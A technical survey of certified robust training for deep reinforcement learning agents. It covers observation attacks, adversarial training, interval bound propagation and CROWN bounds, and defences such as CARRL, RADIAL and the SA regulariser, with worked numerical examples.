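# Certified robust training in deep reinforcement learning: using verified bounds to make adversarial training cheaper and more stable

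## Attacks on an agent's observations, and the cost of training against them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it try actions and favour those that earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network. Such networks can play video games or make a simulated robot run, but they can also fail badly when their input changes by an amount that a person would not notice. Adversarial training guards against this by training the agent on inputs altered to make it perform badly. Finding those inputs requires a search at every training state, which can take more computation than the learning itself. Certified robust training computes a provable limit on the damage that altered inputs can do, and uses it to replace the search, shorten it, or skip it for states that are already safe.

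### States, actions and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and gives the agent a reward $R(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some point on, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

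Most algorithms estimate either the state value or the action value. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average in $s$.

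Nearly all work on robustness uses two algorithms. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes a state and outputs one number $Q_\theta(s,a)$ per action, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. Its greedy policy picks the action with the largest number. Training moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times. It is usually tested on Atari games, where the state is a stack of screen images and there are at most 18 actions.

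Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy directly, and it also handles continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, estimates the advantages, and increases

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,A_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

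The ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and the clipping removes any incentive to move it far. PPO then discards the batch and collects another, so anything that needs its own PPO training also needs its own fresh experience. The usual PPO tasks are simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, whose states have 11 numbers for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 111 for Ant and 376 for Humanoid.

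### The state-adversarial decision process

In an observation attack, the attacker changes the agent's observations but not the environment's true state. For example, a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position can drive into a wall. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds a perturbation set $B(s)$ for every state $s$ to the ordinary process. The attacker $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, and the environment transitions from the true state $s$.

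The set is nearly always a box around the true state,

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

so no coordinate may change by more than the radius $\epsilon$. For Atari a common choice is $\epsilon = 1/255$, one brightness level per pixel. For the robots it runs from 0.05 (Walker2d) to 0.15 (HalfCheetah and Ant), measured on normalised states. The box is a modelling choice, and a fairly crude one. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces it with non-uniform sets, and according to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), defences built on diffusion models can already blunt attacks confined to such a set even when $\epsilon$ is large.

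For a fixed policy, the worst-attack value $\tilde V$ is the return the agent can still expect when the strongest allowed attacker acts at every step. It satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right].$$

The altered observation $\hat s$ appears only in the policy, while rewards and transitions still depend on the true state. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the value under the worst attack from any starting guess.

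Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In a three-state example from the same paper, the best ordinary policy gets no reward once the attacker swaps its observations, while a policy that acts at random in every state gets a positive reward that the attacker cannot reduce. In general, unlike in ordinary Markov decision processes, the best policy may have to randomise, and sometimes no policy is best in every state.

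The gap between an agent's normal value and its value under the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action distribution, measured in total variation (half the summed absolute difference in probabilities). So a policy that barely reacts to small changes cannot lose much. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found the original constant to be wrong and replaced it with $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction is about one per cent, which makes no practical difference. The constant is then 20,000 times the largest reward, whereas the gap can never exceed 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only when the action distribution moves by less than 0.01. The bound justifies training for smoothness,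 but it is far too loose to predict an attacked agent's score.

### The strongest attacker is a reinforcement learner

If the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker faces a Markov decision process. The attacker observes the true state $s$ and chooses the observation $\hat s \in B(s)$ that the agent receives, and the environment then moves to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)$. The attacker receives reward $-r$ when the agent earns $r$. The optimal policy in this process is the strongest possible attack, and the attacker can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

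*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL. A second network outputs a change to the observation, the algorithm clips the result back into $B(s)$, and PPO trains the network on the agent's negated rewards. The attack needs no access to the agent's weights. On Ant, a plain PPO agent scored 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 under random noise. The strongest earlier attack reduced its score to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

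The same paper uses a small grid-world to show why planning matters. The agent follows a lookup table, not a neural network, and without interference it walks straight to its goal. An attacker that can only report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one repeatedly steers it into a trap. The weakness is in the policy, so smoothing a network would not fix it.

SA-RL struggles when observations are images, because its adversary must then output a whole image as its action. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, in which a trained "director" chooses which way to push the agent's choice of action and an "actor" computes the change to the observation that produces that push. The director therefore works in a space the size of the agent's action set. The actor involves no reinforcement learning and takes a single gradient step in the paper's implementation.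 On Pong with a radius of 0.0002, PA-AD took a DQN agent from the top score of 21 to the bottom score of −21, while SA-RL with the same number of training steps left it at 20. However, PA-AD needs the agent's weights, and on HalfCheetah SA-RL did more damage, reducing the return to −660 compared with −356 for PA-AD. Both methods are optimal in theory, but in practice each finds only the best attack its training reaches, so the return measured under a learned adversary is an upper bound on the worst-case return.

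### The min-max objective and the cost of one search

Adversarial training looks for the policy that does best against its own worst attacker:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\nu} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|\nu(s_t)),\ \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)\right].$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a fresh attacker after every update of the agent. The common shortcut treats states one at a time. It picks a loss $L$ that measures how badly an altered observation disturbs the agent at state $s$, and trains with

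$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} L_\theta(\hat s, s)\right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate it. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, took as the loss the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities at the altered observation and at the true one. For one state, the search goes like this:

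1. Start from a random point $x_0$ in $B(s)$.
2. Run the network forward on $x_i$ to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and return to step 2.

The random start matters because some popular losses, such as the distance between the policy's outputs at $\hat s$ and at $s$, have zero gradient at $s$, so a search that began there would never move. Wang used seven steps with $\epsilon = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$ on pixel values from 0 to 255, which lets a pixel cross the whole box in four steps. PGD can still miss the worst point in the box because the loss surface has many local peaks, so it gives a lower bound on the true maximum, while verification gives an upper bound.

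Each step of the attack search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A search of $K$ steps followed by one training update therefore takes $K+1$ backward passes where plain training takes one, so ten steps mean roughly eleven times the gradient work. PPO reduces this ratio a little because it reuses each batch. In Wang's set-up, 16 parallel copies of the game run for 128 steps each, which gives 2,048 observations per batch. Attacking all of them takes 14,336 backward passes, seven for each observation, and PPO's four passes through the batch take another 8,192. Nearly two thirds of the gradient work goes into the attack, over a training run of 100 million steps.

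### Training against a learned adversary

The other route keeps the long-run objective but needs more experience. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the paper that introduced SA-RL, switches between training the agent and training the attacker. First, the attacker is frozen while the agent collects a batch of experience under attack and updates with PPO. Then the agent is frozen while the attacker collects its own batch and updates with PPO on the negated rewards. The published experiments alternated one agent update with one attacker update, so half of all batches trained only the attacker.

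Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for plain PPO. On Ant, both got 10 million. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that old data don't help because the attacker has to learn from experience generated by the current agent, which keeps changing. This had also limited ATLA to algorithms like PPO that discard each batch after using it. They avoid the problem by proving that, in a softened version of the game, the attacker's value function is the agent's worst-case value function with its sign reversed. One network then serves both the agent and the attacker, and the extra experience is no longer necessary.

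PA-ATLA uses the same alternating training as ATLA, with PA-AD as the attacker. It learns faster and addresses a weakness in ATLA, whose agents adapt to the attacker they train with and can remain vulnerable to others. On Ant, the strongest ATLA agent scored 3,765 under SA-RL but 220 under PA-AD, while the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,986 under PA-AD.

That ATLA agent also trained with a penalty that keeps the policy smooth, so its robustness can't be credited to the alternation alone. Without the penalty, the same recurrent network under ATLA kept a reward of only 716 on Ant, while an ordinary network trained with the penalty alone kept 2,511. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested the alternation by itself, with 2 million training steps for every method and 2,328 learned attackers per agent. On HalfCheetah, the ATLA agent dropped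 from 5,401 to 343 under its strongest attacker, and the PA-ATLA agent from 4,294 to 1,934. On Hopper, both kept less than an agent trained with the smoothness penalty alone. Andam and colleagues also found that the attacker settings that work best against one agent are often poor against another. The attacker therefore has to be tuned again for each agent, in both training and testing, which adds computation.

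### Why agents are harder to train this way than image classifiers

Adversarial training came from image classification, where every training image has a correct label and the training set is fixed. The attacker raises the error against the label, and the classifier is trained to lower it. As Wang points out, a reinforcement learner has no labels marking actions as right or wrong. The attack therefore has to rely on the agent's own estimates. One option is to treat the current greedy action as correct, which early in training it often isn't. Another is to follow the gradient of the agent's critic, the network that estimates values, but if that network is poor, the gradient points in the wrong direction. Many attacks also used a copied formula that evaluated the action in the altered state instead of the true one. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected version succeeds more often.

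Attacks also change the training data, because an attacked agent acts differently and so visits different states, which become the next batch. To measure how erratic this can be, Wang attacked each of 50,000 states from 50 random starting points and compared the resulting policies. For a plain PPO agent, the results differed widely even after training had converged. For an adversarially trained agent, large differences remained midway through training but had mostly disappeared by the end. The behaviour that collects the data can therefore change abruptly from one step to the next even when the weights are unchanged, while PPO relies on its policy changing gradually. Wang partly attributes the slow early progress of adversarial training to this.

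Per-state losses and one-step attackers also fail to account for delayed harm. In an example from Nakanishi and colleagues, an agent can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather but a bad choice in fog. A per-state loss measures only whether an attack changes the agent's current action, not which bridge the agent should head for. A one-step attacker likewise tries only to spoil the current action, while the strongest attacker may accept a harmless action now in order to lead the agent somewhere much worse.

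### What the first attempts found

The first attempts, in 2017 and 2018, applied adversarial training from image classification with little change. Behzadan and Munir, for instance, periodically added perturbed states to DQN's replay buffer. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes these perturbations as maximising the error in the network's value prediction. On Pong, where the best possible score is 21, this training raised the score under attack from −21 to −5.

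In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested the approach against stronger attacks, and it performed badly. For PPO, they attacked either half or all of the training steps. The table gives average reward without an attack, then under the strongest of five attacks.

| Task | Plain PPO | Half of steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
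| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

The agents had hardly learned the task. The results for DQN were less dramatic. When half the frames were attacked in training, the Pong score without an attack fell from 21 to 10. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the score stayed at −21, the same as for an agent with no defence.

These numbers became a standard argument for other methods, but the collapse they show depended on the training set-up. PPO learns no action-value network, so the training attack searched for observations with a low state value $V(\hat s)$. The same paper explains that this is the wrong target because it rates the fake state, while what matters is the action the agent will take in the real one. Agents trained against a critic-based attack did better in the 2021 ATLA study, scoring 2,755 on Hopper and 5,241 on HalfCheetah without an attack. They were still not reliably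 more robust than plain PPO. Under the strongest attack, they scored 291 on Hopper, where plain PPO scored 636, and 447 on HalfCheetah, where plain PPO scored −660.

Wang's seven-step search, aimed at the policy's own output, did work on three Atari games with PPO. Under the strongest attack tried on each agent, the Space Invaders score rose from 63 to 2,558, while the score without an attack fell by about 4 per cent. In Boxing, the score under attack rose from −9 to 98. But Wang tested only one-step-at-a-time attacks of the same family as the training attack, and no learned adversary. Naive adversarial training can therefore succeed with a well-aimed attack and many steps, but these tests don't show how well it holds up against an attacker that plans. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make the agent's task easier by starting from an agent that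 already plays well and adapting the strength of the attack during fine-tuning.

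## Verified bounds on what a network can output

A verified bound is a limit that a network's output provably cannot cross for any observation in $B(s)$. For a DQN agent, the useful ones are a lower bound $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}(s,a)$ on each action value:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) \;\le\; Q_\theta(\hat s,a) \;\le\; \overline{Q}(s,a) \qquad \text{for every } \hat s \in B(s).$$

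An attack gives a minimum for the worst-case drop in an action's value, and a verified bound gives a maximum. If PGD finds an observation that lowers the value by 0.3, and the verified lower bound is 0.5 below the normal value, the worst-case drop is between 0.3 and 0.5.

Even a long search can miss a change to the input that makes a network misclassify it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small digit classifier with 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still correctly classified the image as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same allowed changes found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

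Computing the exact worst case is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the units that output $\max(0,z)$. One exact solver, Reluplex, can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Methods that run inside a training loop therefore use bounds that always hold but may be loose. A state is certified if the bounds prove that no allowed change alters the agent's greedy action. Otherwise, a successful attack may exist, or the bounds may be too loose to rule one out.

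### A network with two actions

A network small enough to check by hand makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two actions:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad Q_A = 2h_1 + h_2, \quad Q_B = h_2 - h_1 + 0.3.$$

At the true state $(0.5, 0.2)$ the hidden units are 0.3 and 0.7, so $Q_A = 1.3$ and $Q_B = 0.7$, and the agent chooses A. With a radius of $\epsilon = 0.08$, the attacker can report any $x_1$ from 0.42 to 0.58 and any $x_2$ from 0.12 to 0.28. The most damaging report is $(0.42, 0.28)$, where $Q_A$ falls to 0.98 and $Q_B$ rises to 0.86, so the agent still chooses A. PGD would reach this point quickly but could not prove that no worse point exists.

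### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval and pushes the intervals through layer by layer. It stores each interval as a midpoint $\mu$ and a half-width $r$. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the rule is

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The new lower and upper limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it only needs to act on the two ends, and $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$.

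In the example, both inputs have half-width 0.08. Each ReLU's input depends on both with weight 1 or −1, so its half-width is 0.16. That puts $h_1$ in $[0.14, 0.46]$ and $h_2$ in $[0.54, 0.86]$. In the output layer, $Q_A$ has half-width $2 \times 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.48$ and $Q_B$ has half-width 0.32, so $Q_A \in [0.82, 1.78]$ and $Q_B \in [0.38, 1.02]$. These intervals overlap, so they do not prove that the agent will choose A.

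The bounds are too wide because IBP treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. For $Q_A$ to drop to 0.82, $h_1$ would have to be 0.14 while $h_2$ is 0.54. But $h_1$ is lowest when $x_2 = 0.28$ and $h_2$ is lowest when $x_2 = 0.12$, so no single observation produces both values. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how this error compounds as each layer widens intervals that are already too wide.

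Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound at the last layer without extra computation. Comparing two actions requires only the difference between their values, and here $Q_A - Q_B = 3h_1 - 0.3$ because $h_2$ cancels. Since $h_1$ is at least 0.14, the difference is at least 0.12, so A is certified. With separate intervals for each action, IBP can certify this state only up to a radius of 0.06. Bounding the difference raises this to 0.1, the radius at which a real attack first makes the two actions tie. This works only at the output, so the bounds for a deeper network still lose precision in its earlier layers.

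IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network, one for the midpoints and one for the half-widths. A ten-step PGD search needs twenty passes.

### Linear relaxation and CROWN

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input, so cancellations like the one above survive. The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not a straight line. The best-known method of this family, CROWN, comes from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It works as follows:

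1. Find an interval $[l,u]$ for the input $z$ of every ReLU.
2. If $l \ge 0$, replace the ReLU with $z$ itself. If $u \le 0$, replace it with zero.
3. If the interval contains zero, the ReLU is called unstable. Enclose it between two straight lines, $a z \le \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$, where $a$ can be any number from 0 to 1.
4. Start from the output and substitute backwards, layer by layer. For a lower bound, use the lower line wherever the coefficient is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative; for an upper bound, do the reverse.
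5. What remains is a linear function of the input. Its minimum over the box is its value at the centre minus $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute coefficients.

At $\epsilon = 0.08$ both ReLUs in the example are stable, so steps 3 and 4 reduce to substitution. $Q_A$ becomes $2(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 3x_1 - x_2$, with half-width $0.08 \times 4 = 0.32$. $Q_B$ becomes $2x_2 + 0.3$, with half-width 0.16.

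| Method, at ε = 0.08 | $Q_A$ | $Q_B$ | Largest radius at which separate intervals certify A |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0.82, 1.78] | [0.38, 1.02] | 0.06 |
| Linear relaxation | [0.98, 1.62] | [0.54, 0.86] | 0.10 |

The second row is exact. Its lower limit for A and its upper limit for B are the values at the attacker's best point, $(0.42, 0.28)$.

At the larger radius $\epsilon = 0.2$, the input to $h_1$ lies in $[-0.1, 0.7]$, so that ReLU is unstable and the bound on $Q_A$ depends on the slope $a$ of the lower line. The true minimum of $Q_A$ is 0.6, while IBP gives 0.3. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, uses the same slope for both lines, here 0.875, and gets 0.525. CROWN sets $a$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, and it gets 0.5. CROWN does slightly worse here because it chooses each neuron's slope separately, without considering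 the final output. The best slope is 0.5, which gives the true minimum. Newer versions, such as α,β-CROWN, search for good slopes by gradient ascent. α,β-CROWN also splits the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to decide each one. It took first place in the 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

On real networks, CROWN's rule usually certifies a larger radius than Fast-Lin's. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius was 26 per cent larger on average, and computing it took less than twice as long.

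Linear relaxation still takes a lot of computation, mainly because step 1 needs a separate backward substitution to get a tight interval for each hidden neuron. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total work grows as $m^2n^3$, while a forward pass for one input takes about $mn^2$ multiplications. The ratio is on the order of $mn$, so the work for four layers of 1,024 neurons is equivalent to thousands of forward passes. Parallel hardware shortens the running time, but memory is also a constraint. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that CROWN needed substantially more memory than IBP in one widely used software package. CROWN is still fast compared with other tight methods. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that it is a few orders of magnitude faster than solving the same relaxation with a linear-programming solver.

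The hybrid method CROWN-IBP reduces computation by taking the hidden-layer intervals from IBP and running the backward substitution only for the outputs. The extra computation grows with the number of outputs, and an Atari agent has few. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because training on full linear relaxations could slow training by a factor of hundreds.

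### Why loose bounds still work in training

On an ordinary trained network, IBP bounds are often too wide to be useful. If the training loss includes the bound, gradient descent changes the weights until the bound is tight. In the example, $Q_A$ depends on $x_2$ along two paths, one through $h_1$ with weight −2 and one through $h_2$ with weight +1. These partly cancel, but IBP adds up their sizes. If training removed the connection from $x_2$ to $h_2$, $Q_A$ would become $3x_1 - 2x_2$. With no cancellation, IBP and linear relaxation would both give it a half-width of 0.40. Unlike a loss built on PGD, a loss built on IBP rewards changes of this kind.

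Gowal and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by measuring the verified error, the share of test images for which a verifier could not prove a correct answer everywhere in the box. On handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3, IBP training reduced the verified error to 8.05 per cent, from a previous best of 19.32 per cent. These figures come from an exact solver with a time limit, so they don't depend on verification by IBP. The radius had to be raised gradually from zero during training.

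A network adapts to the specific bound used to train it. In the CROWN-IBP paper, Zhang and colleagues verified an IBP-trained digit classifier at a radius of 0.3 with both IBP and CROWN. The verified error was 10.68 per cent with IBP and 65.26 per cent with CROWN. This can happen because CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but not always. In the two-action network at $\epsilon = 0.2$, CROWN's lower line allows $h_1$ to be as low as −0.1, while IBP keeps it at zero because a ReLU's output cannot be negative.

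Training against attacks doesn't make a network easy to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD attacks with a radius of 2/255, and it classified 72.41 per cent of images correctly under a strong suite of attacks. A verifier with 1,000 seconds per image couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images.

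Training on linear relaxation alone has consistently done worse than training on IBP, even though linear relaxation gives tighter bounds. Zhang and colleagues observed that it kept the weights small as the radius grew, and they suspected that it restricts the network too much. Melis and colleagues cite another explanation, that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. The hybrid avoids much of this difficulty by using the CROWN bound alongside IBP, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it reduced the verified error from 55.88 to 46.03 per cent. So the best bound for checking a finished network may not be the best one for training it, and most of the reinforcement learning methods that followed use IBP for its speed.

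### Certified training of classifiers up to 2026

The leading methods since then combine IBP with attacks. SABR (2023) runs IBP on a small box around a point that PGD has found, and MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses. Neither training loss is a true upper bound, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training. Melis and colleagues replaced the PGD part with a signal from an adversarially trained teacher network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they reached a certified accuracy of 65.08 per cent, compared with 55.99 per cent for plain IBP. At 8/255 the gain was much smaller, from 35.28 to 35.84 per cent. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, re-tuned the main methods with the same budget and found that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also found that the older methods had been under-tuned,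 and that the common practice of choosing settings on the test set had inflated published results. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers a different approach, which limits by design how fast a network's output can change, so certification needs no external verifier. One such network has a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent at 8/255, well above the IBP family.

### Using bounds in training, at execution and in evaluation

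In training, bounds are included in the loss or used to select which samples need an attack, which adds computation to every update. At execution, they can help the agent choose its action, but this adds computation to every decision. In evaluation, they are used to measure how a trained agent might behave under attack.

The main example of using these bounds at execution is CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), from *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020). It works with a trained DQN agent and doesn't change the weights. The agent sees only the altered observation, but the true state must lie within $\epsilon$ of it. CARRL therefore uses Fast-Lin to compute a lower bound on each action's value over the box around the observation, and takes the action with the highest lower bound. The radius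 can differ for each input dimension, which matters for a robot whose sensors measure positions and speeds in different units.

This rule can change the agent's choice. Suppose the two-action network receives the observation $(0.32, 0.2)$ and the radius is 0.05. The plain values are 0.76 for A and 0.70 for B, so an ordinary agent picks A. The lower bounds are 0.56 for A and 0.60 for B, so CARRL picks B, whose value is less sensitive to errors in the observation.

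CARRL also bounds how much worse its chosen action can be than the best action at the true state. This loss is at most the highest upper bound among all actions minus the lower bound of the chosen action. For the observation $(0.5, 0.2)$ at $\epsilon = 0.08$, the bound is $1.62 - 0.98 = 0.64$. The guarantee holds but is loose, because A is the best action everywhere in the box and the actual loss is zero. It also depends on the network's values being correct, which Everett and colleagues assume but training does not ensure.

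Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. An attack with a radius of 0.075 reduced the ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with a radius of 0.1 restored it to 200. One decision took 0.68 milliseconds with the bounds and 0.24 without. In a collision-avoidance task with 11 actions, the times were 1.85 and 0.30 milliseconds. These networks were tiny (the cartpole one had two layers of four units). The attack was a single gradient step aimed at the ordinary decision rule, so an attacker who knows CARRL's rule might do more damage.

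Tighter bounds made little difference. In the collision task, solving the full linear program led to the same action as Fast-Lin more than 99 per cent of the time at radii below 0.1. The bigger problem was that the agent became too cautious. As the radius grew, the lower bounds became so pessimistic that it kept further from the other vehicle, and at a radius of 2.0 it ran away and never reached its goal.

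Verified bounds complement attacks in evaluating classifiers because certified accuracy lies below the true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack lies above it, as *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) points out. For instance, Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 65.08 per cent and an accuracy under attack of 68.39 per cent, which places its true robust accuracy within a range of 3.31 percentage points. An agent's return is harder to bound in this way because one changed action alters everything that follows.

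*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) evaluates agents with Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, this method lists every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. The list includes every action an attacker could make the agent take (the reachable action set). The evaluation then plays the listed action that the agent rates lowest. In the two-action network at $\epsilon = 0.08$, linear relaxation leaves only A on the list, while IBP's separate intervals leave both actions. The IBP version would therefore play B, which no allowed attack can cause, so loose bounds can make an agent look less robust than it is.

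### What the word "certified" promises

Oikarinen and colleagues build the loss for their training method, RADIAL, from IBP bounds, but they decline to call the method a "certified defense". In a footnote, they call the term misleading because such methods "cannot provide any certificates on unseen data". The bounds computed in training hold only for the states in the training batch and only for the current weights, which change with the next update. Each new state needs its own bounds, and these may fail to certify anything. Training with bounds makes certification more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

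CARRL fits the term "certified" better because it computes new bounds at every decision. Everett and colleagues also distinguish "verified robust" from "certified", two terms that others often confuse. A network is verified robust at an input if no allowed change to that input alters its decision. An algorithm is certified if it provides a bound on how far its answer can be from the best one. CARRL meets the second definition even at states where an attack could change its action. "Certified robust training" describes how an agent was trained, and any guarantee about the trained agent needs a separate check at each state it encounters.

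## Replacing the attack with a bound in the training loss

A verified bound depends on the network's weights, so training can minimise it instead of the damage that PGD finds. Most later methods build on two losses of this kind. The state-adversarial (SA) regulariser adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for how far an attack can move the agent's choice of action. RADIAL mixes the ordinary loss with a pessimistic loss computed from bounds.

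### The SA penalty for DQN

Zhang and colleagues derived the SA regulariser from their result that an attacker can cost the agent at most a constant times the largest change in its action distribution. A greedy DQN agent puts all its probability on one action, so this change is 0 if the attack leaves the action alone and 1 if it doesn't. A quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the regulariser uses the gap between action values instead:

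$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{DQN}} = \sum_s \max\left\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*}\left[Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\right],\ -c\right\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers at the true state. The term in square brackets is a rival action's lead over $a^*$ at the altered observation, and a positive lead means the attack has changed the agent's choice. The floor $-c$ switches the penalty off once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ everywhere in the box. The sum runs over the training batch, and Zhang and colleagues added it to the DQN loss with a weight between 0.005 and 0.02.

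In the two-action network from the previous section, with $\epsilon = 0.08$, the attacker's best report still leaves action A ahead by 0.12, so the inner maximum is −0.12. With $c = 0.1$, the loss for this state is at its floor and contributes no gradient. With $c = 1$, training would keep pushing the two action values apart even though no attack works.

The penalty treats the agent's own choice as correct, so it can't be applied until that choice is reasonable. The SA-DQN agents trained for 6 million steps, with no penalty for the first 1.5 million. The radius then rose from zero to its full value over 4 million steps.

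### The SA penalty for PPO

PPO's policy gives every action a probability, so training can penalise the change in the distribution itself. Total variation is awkward to compute for most distributions. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, because total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. A typical robot policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that is the same in every state. The penalty is then

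$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{PPO}} = \frac12 \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\right),$$

which is half the squared shift in the mean action, measured against the policy's own random spread. Take a robot with one joint, a mean action of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If an attack can move the mean anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3, the worst shift is 0.3 and the penalty is $\frac12 (0.3/0.5)^2 = 0.18$.

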